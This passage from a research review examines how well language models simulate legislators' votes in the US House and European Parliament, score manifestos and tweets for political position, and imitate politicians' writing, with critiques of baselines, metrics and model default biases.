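Political Actor Agent probably does about as well as the party-line baseline. That would be a respectable result for a forecast, because the baseline uses how each party's majority actually voted, while the system has to predict it. But it would not show that the system represents individual members.

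A fairer baseline would give every member the simulated vote of their own party's leader. The system already produces those votes, so this would need no new simulation. Any accuracy beyond this baseline would most plausibly come from information about the members, since the baseline already accounts for the predicted party line.

### The European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament belong to both a national party and a European group, which sometimes want them to vote differently. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. For each proposal, the prompt included one speech by a representative of each group, in random order and without the speakers' names or groups.

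They chose Llama 3.1 because its training data ended before January 2024, when the first of these votes took place. This is a better safeguard against leakage than hiding names, but it isn't complete. One of the 47 proposals was the AI Act, and the parliament had already voted on its negotiating position on that law in June 2023.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues used the weighted F1 score instead. For each option, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that option that are right) with recall (the share of real votes of that kind that the model finds):

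F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the three options' F1 values, weighting each by how common the option is. A rule that always predicts yes has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on yes votes, for an F1 of 0.87. It scores zero on the other two options, so its weighted score is 0.87 × 0.77, or about 0.67 (the exact figure was 0.666).

The best simulation used the larger Llama model, with written reasoning before each vote, and scored 0.793. The larger Qwen model, from China, scored 0.789. Kreutner and colleagues also built a stronger baseline, which classifies each group spokesperson's speech as positive or negative and assigns that position to the whole group. With a small language model (BERT) trained on earlier speeches, it scored 0.762. This baseline is close to a predicted party line, the comparison missing from the study of the House.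 It has one advantage over the simulation because it uses which group each speech came from.

| Group, from left to right | Simulation | Spokesperson's speech | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
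| ECR (conservatives) | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
| ID (far right) | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that the model predicts centre-left and progressive groups best and the groups at the edges worst. The scores support this, but the last column changes how to interpret them. Renew's members voted yes about 93% of the time (inferred from the always-yes score), and for them the simulation does no better than always predicting yes. It does far better than that for ID, whose members voted yes only about 30% of the time. The simulation clearly captures that ID opposes many proposals, but it often gets wrong which ones.

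The simulation correctly predicted a group's majority position on a proposal 86.3% of the time. Some of the mistakes seem to reflect a group's reputation rather than its record. ID supported rules on ozone-depleting substances and on information for green consumers, but the simulated ID opposed both. Other mistakes went in the opposite direction, with the simulated ECR supporting rules on fluorinated gases and the energy performance of buildings that the real ECR opposed.

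Kreutner and colleagues also checked whether the model gave everyone in a party the same vote. Simulated members voted only slightly more uniformly than real ones. The median variance of votes within national parties was 0.11 in the simulation, compared with 0.13 in reality, and within European groups it was 0.08, compared with 0.10.

Some of that variety may be noise. The researchers ran every prompt three times, and across their models the three answers were identical in 87.1% of cases. If the two options are coded 0 and 1, disagreement in the other 12.9% implies a random variance of about 0.04 in a single run, which would be a substantial part of a variance of 0.08 or 0.11. Matching variances also don't show that the members who dissented in the simulation were the ones who actually did.

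### Names, parties and speeches

A model may recall a well-known politician's politics from the name alone. To test this, Kreutner and colleagues gave the smaller Llama model different parts of the persona prompt.

| Information in the persona prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all attributes | 0.728 |

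When given only a member's name, the model predicted votes barely better than always predicting a yes. Adding the national party produced nearly all of the improvement that the full list of attributes did. This agrees with research on the real parliament, which finds that members answer mainly to their national party. The model can therefore predict some defections from a European group using only a party label, because a member's whole national party may have broken with the group. A demanding baseline for this parliament would predict that each member follows the national party's line. Larger models probably have more information about individual members, so they might predict votes better from the name alone.

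Kreutner and colleagues then tested how much the speeches mattered by having the larger Llama model rewrite each one to argue the opposite. Human annotators read one rewritten speech per proposal and agreed that 43 of the 47 had changed sides. In runs without written reasoning, the reversed speeches lowered the weighted F1 only from 0.772 to 0.753. A simulated Socialist mostly voted yes even when the speeches mostly opposed the proposal, while simulated members of The Left, ECR and ID changed their votes much more often.

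Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the model cannot maintain a persona whose politics are far from its own, so new arguments change its votes more easily. A simpler possibility follows from the voting formula, in which the same push changes a nearly indifferent member's chance of voting yes more than a nearly certain member's. Lowering b·x − a by 0.5 reduces a 50% chance of voting yes to 31%, but a 95% chance only to 87%. Personas from groups that often split or oppose proposals would then change their votes more, whatever the model's own leanings. Comparing only personas that started with similar chances of voting yes would separate the two explanations.

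Speeches matter much more when they come from the member who is voting. The European study by Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each member's own speech, and withholding it cut accuracy from 84% to 50%, no better than chance. When the speech was included, adding the member's political group changed accuracy by little more than three points at most. The order of difficulty also changed, with GPT-4o correctly predicting 86% of ID's votes but only 75% of The Left's and 66% of the Greens'. Yang and colleagues suspect that far-right speeches are more direct.

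High accuracy in that design mostly shows that the model can infer a member's vote from their speech, which would not be available to a simulation meant to forecast votes before the debate. Even with the speech, GPT-4o tended to mistake criticism for opposition, as when a member called a policy's implementation disappointing and slow but voted for the proposal.

### Abstentions

The European simulation failed most clearly at predicting abstentions. The larger Llama model almost never predicted one, and it never predicted abstention as a group's line, although ID in particular often took that position. Excluding the cases where a group's line was to abstain raises the model's success rate at predicting group lines from 86.3% to 90.2%. The larger Qwen model predicted abstentions more often, but only 13% of those predictions were correct, and it identified fewer than 10% of the actual abstentions.

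Kreutner and colleagues offer three explanations. First, hardly any of the speeches were neutral, so the prompts contained few arguments for abstaining. Second, most real abstentions come from opposition groups, which can abstain more freely than a governing coalition that needs its votes. Third, a member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid offending either, but a simulated member faces no consequences for offending them.

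Written reasoning helped one small model identify abstentions slightly better. With Wikipedia summaries as personas, the smaller Qwen model correctly identified 19 abstentions when it answered directly and 199 when it reasoned first. Even with reasoning, its F1 score for abstentions was only 0.11.

In the House study, Li and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1 of 92.2%, the plain average of the F1 values for yes, no and abstain. This figure is hard to explain. Even if the system predicted yes and no votes perfectly, it would need an F1 of 76.6% for abstentions to reach that average (3 × 92.2 − 200). If abstentions included absences, many would be due to illness or travel, which neither a legislator's profile nor a bill reveals. Either the abstentions in this dataset were unusually predictable, or the score does not measure what its description implies. Separate F1 values for yes, no and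 abstain would show which explanation is correct.

### Defections and simulated ideal points

Defections give the most information about individual legislators, but they are rare. In 2022, only one Democrat sided with the party on less than 90% of party-unity votes, according to Roll Call's *2022 Vote Studies* (2023).

No published study appears to report separately how well simulated legislators predict defections. The nearest evidence is a remark by Kreutner and colleagues that their models have difficulty predicting when members of centrist parties will vote against their group. For the Socialists, Renew and the Greens, the model usually predicted the group's line correctly, so most of its errors were on members who departed from that line. A model can therefore score above 0.9 on a group and still mispredict the votes that distinguish its members.

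It also appears that no published study has fitted ideal points to the votes of simulated legislators and compared them with the real members' positions. Holding each bill's a and b at the values estimated from the real votes would put both sets of positions on one scale. The comparison would then show whether the simulated parties are too far apart, are too united or have their members in the wrong order, faults that can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

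The necessary data are available from Voteview, which publishes every member's votes in Congress along with party-unity scores. The 47 European proposals would be a weaker basis because most passed easily, so any estimate of a member's position would depend on a handful of close votes.

### How models vote without a persona

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House, but gave no name, party or district. They then combined these votes with those of 1,327 real members of both chambers and used W-NOMINATE to estimate ideal points for models and legislators in the same two-dimensional space. That space includes 42 of the models.

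On the main left-right dimension, the models' positions covered nearly the whole gap between the parties and fell to the left of the typical Republican. GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, among the most liberal. On the second dimension, which Aldahoul and colleagues associate with civil rights and social justice, most models were more liberal than the median Democrat.

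A model can score between the two parties without having moderate positions. Aldahoul and colleagues explain that strongly partisan positions on different topics can cancel out, as they found in the models' survey answers. A tendency to vote yes could have the same effect. The majority party decides which bills reach the House floor, and control of the House changed several times in this period. A member who voted yes on everything would therefore side with Democrats on Democratic bills and with Republicans on Republican bills, and would score somewhere in the middle.

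The European study suggests that this tendency is real. Kreutner and colleagues also ran their models without a persona, using only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The two larger models each voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, and the smaller Llama model voted for 46. The researchers interpret this as a centre-left bias because the three models' votes most closely match the party lines of the Socialists and Renew. But those groups supported nearly everything, so a model with no political leaning that always voted yes would match them too. When Yang and colleagues withheld the speeches from GPT-4o, it also voted yes on almost every motion.

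Reversing the speeches partly tests whether the models respond to the arguments. The larger Llama model's yes votes fell from 43 to 32, so it did respond. Neither Qwen model changed any votes.

Other models lean towards no. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or a no. One refused nearly every question in the main test. Of the other eight, Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice, so it voted against change in either direction.

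On a questionnaire about policy proposals, the same eight models generally agreed most with parties of the left, but on the referendums most of them agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right. Their votes also varied with language. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, voted yes on 65% of the referendums in German and 94% in Italian. A model therefore has no single default position that a researcher could measure once and subtract from every simulation.

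Part of the models' default political leaning comes from training them as assistants. Aldahoul and colleagues asked three families of models questions from a large American survey before and after this training. Before it, the models were mostly near the political centre. All three families then moved left, close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. The training may affect simulated votes in Congress differently from survey answers.

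### How a default can pull a persona

A persona prompt changes how a model votes, but it may not completely remove the model's default. Suppose one simulated vote in five follows an always-yes default and the other four are faithful to the persona. Renew's members would then vote yes 94% of the time instead of 93%, a barely noticeable change, while ID's would vote yes 44% of the time instead of 30%. A default that is equally strong for every group therefore most distorts the results for groups whose voting differs most from it.

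A pull towards yes and a pull towards the left are different errors in the voting formula. The first adds a constant to b·x − a on every bill. The second lowers the member's position, x, so its effect depends on which side the bill favours. The table shows both errors for Max, the invented legislator at 0.3. The first row is the bill that would move tax policy from −0.2 to 0.6, and the second row is a later bill to reverse that change. The pull towards yes adds 0.5, and the pull towards the left moves Max from 0.3 to −0.2.

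| Bill | Max's chance of voting yes | With a pull towards yes | With a pull to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves tax policy to the right | 58% | 76% | 21% |
| Moves it back to the left | 42% | 62% | 79% |

Researchers can distinguish a leftward pull from a tendency to approve any proposal by checking errors on left-wing and right-wing proposals separately, as Barmettler did for models without personas. An overall count of wrong votes would combine the two. The distinction also matters for correcting the errors, because reminding a model that its persona is conservative could reduce a leftward pull but might do little about a tendency to approve.

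Some evidence suggests that a model's defaults influence how its personas vote. The European simulations predicted too many yes votes overall, which is what a default of always voting yes would produce. A similar default could explain why some right-wing types in Chumacero's Chilean study agreed with left-wing members until he removed the proposals that nearly every type approved. But a bias towards yes cannot explain why the simulated ID opposed environmental rules that the real group supported. Those errors are closer to caricature, with the model giving the group the votes that its reputation suggests.

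### Simulations judged by plausibility

Some studies simulate legislators without comparing the results with real votes. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (Baker and Azher, 2024) had GPT-3.5 play six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Each simulated senator had a name, a party, years of service, a short description and a memory of the discussion so far. The senators debated the war in Ukraine and, separately, what new laws the United States needed.

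A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer then rated how believable ten runs of each debate were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The teacher's ratings averaged 8.1 for the Ukraine debates and 6.4 for the other topic, while the staffer's averaged 6.8 and 7.2. The two raters partly agreed, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their scores. Baker and Azher left comparison with real outcomes for later work.

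Believability is a weak test, because raters can only judge whether a speech sounds like something the senator might say. GPT-3.5 also wrote the senators' descriptions. It described Marco Rubio's policies as "aimed at advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", which would suit almost any senator. The simulated Rubio called for substantial military aid to Ukraine, but in April 2024 the real Rubio was one of 15 Republican senators who voted against a package containing such aid. The cases differ, because in the simulated debate Russia was about to overrun Ukraine, and the real package covered other countries too. Still, a rater who found the speech convincing would have had no reason to suspect a mismatch.

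When Baker and Azher added news of an imminent Russian victory to their simulation, senators who had hesitated agreed to emergency aid, and the committee reached a consensus. They suggest that such simulations could help identify what encourages bipartisanship. But assistant models tend to be agreeable, and a group of them might compromise on almost anything. Running the method on past disputes in which the real committee stayed divided would show whether the simulated senators can also fail to agree.

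Simulated legislators can be judged against theory instead of by raters. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated parliaments in seven countries as they considered 100 invented bills on subjects such as welfare and agriculture. It compared their behaviour with the predictions of political science, for instance about the influence of interest groups. Because the bills are invented, the model cannot recall how real members voted on them, and researchers can switch off one influence while holding the others constant.

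The drawback is that there is no real vote to check the simulation against. Onami and colleagues also set the payoff for members elected by a district, weighting the district's interests at 0.7 and the party's position at 0.3. If the simulated members put their districts first, they are following the design. The real state legislators Matsusaka studied mostly followed their own ideology when it conflicted with opinion in their district.

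## Reading political text and writing it in a politician's name

The two raters of the simulated Senate committee could judge whether a speech was believable, but not how far left or right it was. Language models can help because they are good at scoring a text's political position. Researchers have mostly tested this skill on texts that politicians wrote, and have rarely used it to check what models write in politicians' names.

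### Asking and averaging

Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave a model one sentence or tweet at a time and asked it to place the text on a scale from 0 to 100. The model could answer that the text had no relevant content. They averaged the numeric answers to get the position of the whole document, or of the politician who posted the tweets. If a five-sentence manifesto gets 20, 35, no score, 30 and 15, its position is 25.

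One of their tests used 18 British manifestos, which political scientists had already coded sentence by sentence on economic and social policy. The best models' correlations with the expert coding were above 0.9, about as high as those of paid crowd workers. Agreement was also high when comparing manifestos from the same party in different years, such as Labour's, which tests whether a model can track changes in a party's positions. But with about six manifestos per party, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.99.

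The manifestos and the expert codes were public before these models existed, so the models may have been trained on them. To rule this out, Le Mens and Gallego used 899 tweets that members of Congress posted after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. About 20 Americans rated each tweet from left to right without knowing who wrote it. The table shows correlations with their average ratings.

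| Method | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained on a million congressional tweets | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Word frequencies | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and may have included some of the tweets, so GPT-4's row is better evidence. GPT-4's within-party correlations understate its accuracy because the human ratings are noisy. Their reliability was 0.80 for Democrats' tweets and 0.87 for Republicans', so even a perfect reader would reach correlations of only about 0.89 and 0.93 (the square roots of the reliabilities). GPT-4 predicted an additional person's rating of a tweet as accurately as the average of five other people's ratings did, or three people's for Republicans' tweets alone. Scoring the whole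 set with GPT-4 cost about $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

The models declined to score many tweets, usually ones that people also found unpolitical. Human raters could decline too, and they gave the tweets GPT-4o skipped an average of 11.6 ratings, compared with 18.7 for those it scored.

Le Mens and Gallego then averaged the scores of 100 tweets for each of 98 senators. The averages correlated highly with scores based on the senators' votes, both overall and within parties. This is a better result than O'Hagan and Schein got for Republicans' tweets, but O'Hagan and Schein used an older model and compared the tweets' scores with the model's ratings of the politicians by name, not with votes.

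The amount of text in each prompt can matter. When the models read a whole manifesto at once, their within-party agreement with the experts fell. Le Mens and Gallego suspect that scoring sentence by sentence works better because the human coders did the same. Putting all of a senator's tweets in one prompt, however, made little difference.

### Summarising before scoring

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, used language models to score policy positions from whole manifestos. Three models each wrote a short English summary of a manifesto's policy on one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without, and the researchers averaged the 18 scores. They did this for six issues in 235 manifestos written in 21 languages.

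For most issues, the correlation between the models' scores and expert surveys was 0.87 to 0.92. To see how high it could reasonably be, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts in one survey randomly in half and correlated the two halves' average scores. That correlation was typically about 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

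A model could still have recognised a party and recalled its reputation. When Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so the names had almost no effect at the scoring stage. But the models that wrote the summaries had read the original manifestos with the names included, so recall could have influenced the summaries.

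When summarizing a manifesto that did not mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the document's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often reported no explicit position. The inference may usually be right, but a party whose view on the issue is unusual for its ideology would get the wrong score, even if its name were removed from the summary.

### Turning documents into survey answers

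In Burnham's Semantic Scaling, the model only decides whether a text expresses a particular stance, which is less demanding than placing the text on a scale. It receives a document and a hypothesis, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans", and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the document. Burnham used a small open model trained for this kind of judgement.

Counting the results for each author gives something like a completed questionnaire, except that people answer some questions hundreds of times and others never. Burnham treats each document as a draw that may be, say, a conservative statement about guns. The probability follows the formula for roll-call votes, F(b·x − a), except that a and b belong to the topic instead of a bill. The model fits the number of such statements out of all the author's documents, so posting a lot does not in itself make someone look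 extreme. Thirty conservative statements about guns are 30% of the output of someone with 100 documents but 0.6% for someone with 5,000. The model counts liberal statements on each topic separately, because the same person can make both kinds.

Burnham applied the method to 433 members of the 117th Congress, using 425,028 tweets and sentences from newsletters. The topics included abortion, guns, the border, the most discussed bills, and attitudes to the parties and their leaders. The resulting ideal points correlated at 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE. In the invented two-party chamber described earlier, giving every member their party's average also produced a correlation of 0.95, so this figure does not show that the method can order members of the same party.

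Semantic Scaling and DW-NOMINATE both placed Joe Manchin, Kyrsten Sinema, Susan Collins and Mitt Romney among the most moderate senators. Both also placed the Squad further right than most observers would, which shows that two methods can agree on a member and both be wrong. DW-NOMINATE made this error because the Squad voted against Democratic bills, and Semantic Scaling made it because it counted their criticism of Democratic leaders as a sign of conservatism. When Burnham measured feelings about each party separately, the Squad were more hostile to Republicans than the average Democrat was, and also less warm towards their own party.

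Another test used 10,000 politically active Twitter users. Burnham compared Semantic Scaling with Tweetscores, which infer a user's ideology from the accounts they follow, and picked the 100 users on whom the two methods disagreed most. A research assistant read 25 political tweets by each user and labelled the user liberal, moderate or conservative. These labels correlated at 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and 0.18 with Tweetscores. The test is somewhat biased towards Semantic Scaling, because both it and the assistant judged users by their tweets, but the difference is large.

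### The right order at the wrong level

A method can put parties in the right order and still place nearly all of them too far to one side. Corti and Siraj (2026) found this in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, which applied the asking-and-averaging method to manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament election. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every sentence from 0 to 5 for its support for environmental protection and, separately, for climate policy. Corti and Siraj averaged the three models' results for 25 parties. They then converted scores from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, a standard survey of political scientists, to the same scale and compared the two.

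| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mean bias (models minus experts) | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Parties within one expert standard deviation | 57% | 39% |
| Spread of parties, models divided by experts | 1.01 | 1.15 |

The high rank correlations alone are not enough to validate the models' scores, because the models placed parties about three-quarters of a point too far towards the green end of a five-point scale. On climate, the scores for most parties differed from the experts' average by more than one standard deviation of the experts' answers.

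Most of the error came from scoring parties as too green. If every party had been scored too green, the bias would equal the absolute error. For environmental protection the two differ by only 0.08, so scores that were not green enough account for about 5% of the total error. For climate change the share is about 8%.

Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the scores. A researcher comparing how green two parties are can mostly ignore a shift that affects both. But suppose a campaign group counts parties above 2.5 as supporters of climate policy. If the shift is the same everywhere, the group will wrongly include every party that the experts place between about 1.7 and 2.5.

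Corti and Siraj think the main cause is that manifestos are promises written to win votes, while experts also consider what parties do. Benoit and colleagues' results support this. Their models also scored manifestos as greener than experts scored the parties, and so did the Manifesto Project, whose human coders label manifestos sentence by sentence. Very few manifestos opposed environmental policies. If this explanation is right, the models read the manifestos correctly, but the manifestos describe the parties flatteringly.

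That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias also differed between models given the same sentences. On environmental protection it was +0.48 for Claude and +0.87 for both GPT-4o and Gemini, and on climate it ranged from +0.51 to +1.12. The scale may have contributed. A score of 0 covered both neutral and hostile sentences, and sentences the model labeled off topic were excluded. The share of sentences scored varied widely, from about 4% for GPT-4o to 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. However, GPT-4o and Gemini had the same environmental bias, so skipping sentences does not by itself explain the differences.

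Every batch of sentences also included the party's name and European group. The prompt instructed the models not to use this information, but Corti and Siraj have not yet repeated the test without it. Some of the agreement on order may therefore come from the parties' reputations.

### Tweets from a digital twin of Congress

When a model writes in a politician's name, the usual test is whether anyone can tell the result from the politician's own writing. Helm and colleagues ran a statistical version of this test on 100 members of Congress, using three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The first received a generic instruction, the second received an instruction naming the member it was to write as, and the third also received one of that member's earlier tweets.

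For each member, each version wrote 100 tweets by completing the opening words of real ones. Helm and colleagues converted the generated tweets and 100 different real tweets by the same member into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right.

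| Generated by | Average detectability |
|---|---|
| Model with a generic instruction | 0.57 |
| Model told the member's name | 0.49 |
| Model told the name and shown an earlier tweet | 0.24 |
| The member (two samples of real tweets) | 0.10 |

The last row is a human floor. It gives the score for telling apart two batches of a member's own tweets, which also differ a little. Sixteen of the 100 simulated members scored no higher than their own floor. If the score rises linearly from 0 at chance to 1 at perfect accuracy, 0.24 means the classifier was right about 62% of the time.

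The member's name helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from the earlier tweet, which Helm and colleagues chose for its similarity to the real tweet the model was completing. The model therefore had a real opening and a closely related example of the member's writing, and could do well by staying close to both. The test shows that the model can continue a member's tweets convincingly, but it is weaker evidence that the model could write for the member on a new subject.

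Low detectability is also weak evidence that a simulated member takes the right positions. Embeddings capture subject matter and style, so a tweet for a border bill can have an embedding close to that of a tweet against it. A simulated member could write about the right subjects in the right tone and take the wrong side on a few of them without becoming much easier to detect.

### Predicting votes from generated tweets

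Helm and colleagues also tested whether the generated tweets contain information about votes. For each of 13 House bills, they had ChatGPT write 20 questions, such as whether the member supported the bill's relief measures. Each simulated member answered every question 20 times, each time in a tweet. They averaged the embeddings of the answers and measured how far apart the members were. They then predicted each member's vote from the actual votes of the members with the most similar answers.

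Median accuracy over the 13 bills was 87%, compared with 88% for the party-line baseline. Using the real earlier tweets shown to the model, instead of the tweets it generated, gave only 62%, the same as predicting that everyone would vote with the majority of the House.

Helm and colleagues take the rise from 62% to 87% as evidence that the model adds relevant information to the tweets it is shown, but that information may be little more than the member's party. The prompt contains the member's name, and a model that recognises it can usually infer the party and write a Democratic or Republican answer. Predictions from such answers would be about as accurate as the party line, which matches the observed result. Adding the member's party to the real tweets would be a simple test of this.

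There is some evidence that Helm and colleagues' method captures information beyond party. They report that it did better than the party-line baseline on bills where that baseline did badly. They also calculated a "flip score" for senators on four bills that the House had already voted on. The score is high when a senator's generated tweets are close to those of a House member from the same party who broke with the party on that bill. The share of senators who broke with their party rose from about 10% at the lowest score to 32% at the highest, according to a straight line fitted to the results.

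This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find possible rebels, but part of the pattern does not depend on individual senators. If nobody in a senator's party voted against the party in the House, the senator's score is automatically zero. A party that was united in the House will often be united in the Senate too, so the score would have some success even if the tweets contained no information about individuals. Comparing senators of the same party on the same bill would remove this effect.

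### Debaters judged by readers

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, used human raters instead of a classifier. They had ChatGPT answer questions from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, while impersonating the original speakers, half of whom were politicians. A representative sample of 948 British people then rated the speakers' real answers and the generated ones.

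Readers rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they compared two side by side. They also rated the generated answers as much more coherent and relevant, by more than a standard deviation in the one-at-a-time ratings. The comparison is partly unfair because the real speakers had no time to prepare their answers carefully.

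When Herbold and colleagues attached a real answer to the wrong speaker, readers rated its authenticity 0.46 standard deviations lower. Readers therefore had some idea of what a given speaker would say and were not simply approving everything.

But they found generated answers just as authentic when the content departed from the speaker's real answer as when it matched. Other participants compared each generated answer with the real one, and judged about half of the pairs to be different in content and only a third to be similar. Similarity was almost uncorrelated with authenticity (−0.16).

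Answers with different content can still express the same position. A minister might defend a policy on grounds of cost one day and fairness the next. Herbold and colleagues did not score the answers for position, so their results cannot show how often ChatGPT put a speaker on the wrong side of an issue, though they do show that readers' ratings would be a poor way to measure this.

Readers know most public figures by reputation and party label, and a caricature fits that impression well. It may fit better than the truth when a politician or group holds an unexpected view. ID, for example, supported some environmental rules, so a simulated ID speech against those rules would sound more authentic to readers than a real one in favour of them.

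### Generated speeches and drift in debates

*ParliaBench* (2025), a benchmark for generated UK Parliament speeches, tries to measure political content as well as quality. The study trained five language models further on real Westminster speeches and generated about 28,000 new ones. It scored the generated speeches for language, coherence and political fit. The two measures of political fit use embeddings to compare a speech with its intended party and part of the political spectrum. The extra training improved most of the scores.

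These measures should detect a Labour speech that sounds Conservative. They are less suited to finding differences between Labour members, because a model that gave every member the same typical Labour speech could score well on party fit. The party-line baseline for votes has the same problem.

A simulated politician may also start a debate with the right position and then drift away from it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) tracked the attitudes of simulated Republicans and Democrats as they debated divisive political issues. The attitudes tended to move towards the model's own default view, even when the debaters belonged to the same party. Real groups of like-minded people often become more extreme when they discuss an issue.

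The researchers then changed the model's default view with further training, and the simulated partisans moved towards the new default. This is good evidence that the default caused the drift and that the debaters were not just responding to persuasive arguments. The models were much weaker than current ones, which may hold a position better. Still, a consensus like the one in the simulated Senate committee could also come from the model's default view, and checking the personas' positions before the debate would not reveal this.

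### Scoring generated text in the same way as real text

Researchers who have a tested method for scoring politicians' real tweets or speeches can apply it to ones a model generates in the same politicians' names. They can then compare the real and generated positions directly instead of asking whether the text sounds right.

Scoring real and model-written texts with the same method is important because most of the method's biases then cancel out. The table shows three invented politicians from one party on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The scoring model places every real text 8 points too far left.

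| | True position | Real tweets, as scored | Generated tweets, as scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 60 | 52 | 62 |
| Hugo | 70 | 62 | 64 |
| Irma | 80 | 72 | 66 |
| Mean | 70 | 62 | 64 |

Comparing the generated tweets with the real tweets shows that the simulation moves the party 2 points to the right and shrinks the distance between Greta and Irma from 20 points to 4. A correlation would miss both faults. Comparing the generated tweets with the true positions would instead suggest that the simulation moves the party 6 points to the left, but this apparent shift comes from the scoring.

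Helm and colleagues' design includes 100 generated and 100 real tweets for each of 100 members, which is most of what this would need. Scoring all 20,000 would cost about $33 at the price Le Mens and Gallego paid. If the scores of a member's individual tweets have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 tweets has a standard error of 2, and the difference between the member's real and generated averages has a standard error of 2.8. A gap of 6 points would be clear for a single member, as would an average shift of less than 1 point across all 100. Comparing two batches of real tweets by the same member would again provide the human floor.

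The prompts would have to change, though, because a model given the opening of a real tweet and a similar tweet can copy the member's position from them. Giving the model only the member's name and a topic would test what position it produces on its own. The real tweets used for comparison should cover the same topics, since a member may be further from the centre on guns than on trade.

The biases may also fail to cancel if the scoring model treats generated text differently from real text. Herbold and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers contained far fewer phrases such as "I think" than the real speakers' answers. If a scoring model treats plain assertion as a sign of strong views, it will rate the generated text as more extreme even when the position is the same. To check this, researchers could have a model rewrite real tweets in its own style without changing their positions, and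 see whether the scores change.

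## Whether models exaggerate the distance between parties

For whole parties, a simpler check than scoring generated text is to ask a model where a party stands on an issue, then compare its answer with where the party's supporters place themselves on the same scale in a survey. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* to test whether models place the Democratic and Republican parties too far apart.

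### Two parties on ten survey scales

Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. Nine use a scale from 1 to 7, and the tenth, on abortion, uses 1 to 4. On health insurance, for example, 1 stands for a government plan that covers all medical costs and 7 for private insurance. The researchers arranged every scale so that higher numbers were on the Republican side. At least 2,800 Republicans and 4,200 Democrats answered each question.

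The survey asks people to place themselves and each party. This gives two human figures for each party: the average of where its supporters place themselves, and the average of where people place the party. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B) also placed the parties, answering each question 20 times. The table gives results for five of the questions, with the Republican figure before the Democratic one. The last row is calculated from the published means.

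| Question | Supporters' own answers | People's guesses | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 4.90 / 3.10 | 5.13 / 2.88 | 7.00 / 3.00 | 6.90 / 2.30 |
| Defence spending | 4.69 / 3.68 | 5.12 / 3.63 | 5.00 / 3.00 | 6.70 / 4.10 |
| Government aid to Black Americans | 5.09 / 3.80 | 4.52 / 3.19 | 4.00 / 2.00 | 6.63 / 1.75 |
| Rights of accused people | 4.56 / 4.07 | 4.09 / 3.37 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 6.25 / 3.20 |
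| Women's role in society | 2.83 / 2.56 | 3.74 / 2.95 | 4.00 / 1.00 | 3.60 / 1.00 |
| Average party gap, nine seven-point questions | 1.13 | 1.52 | 2.15 | 3.70 |

GPT-3.5 put the parties more than three times as far apart as their supporters are. People exaggerate the distance too, but much less. Other surveys find the same tendency in people. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), Democrats and Republicans guessed how much a typical member of the other party supports political violence and undemocratic practices, and the average guess was too high on every question.

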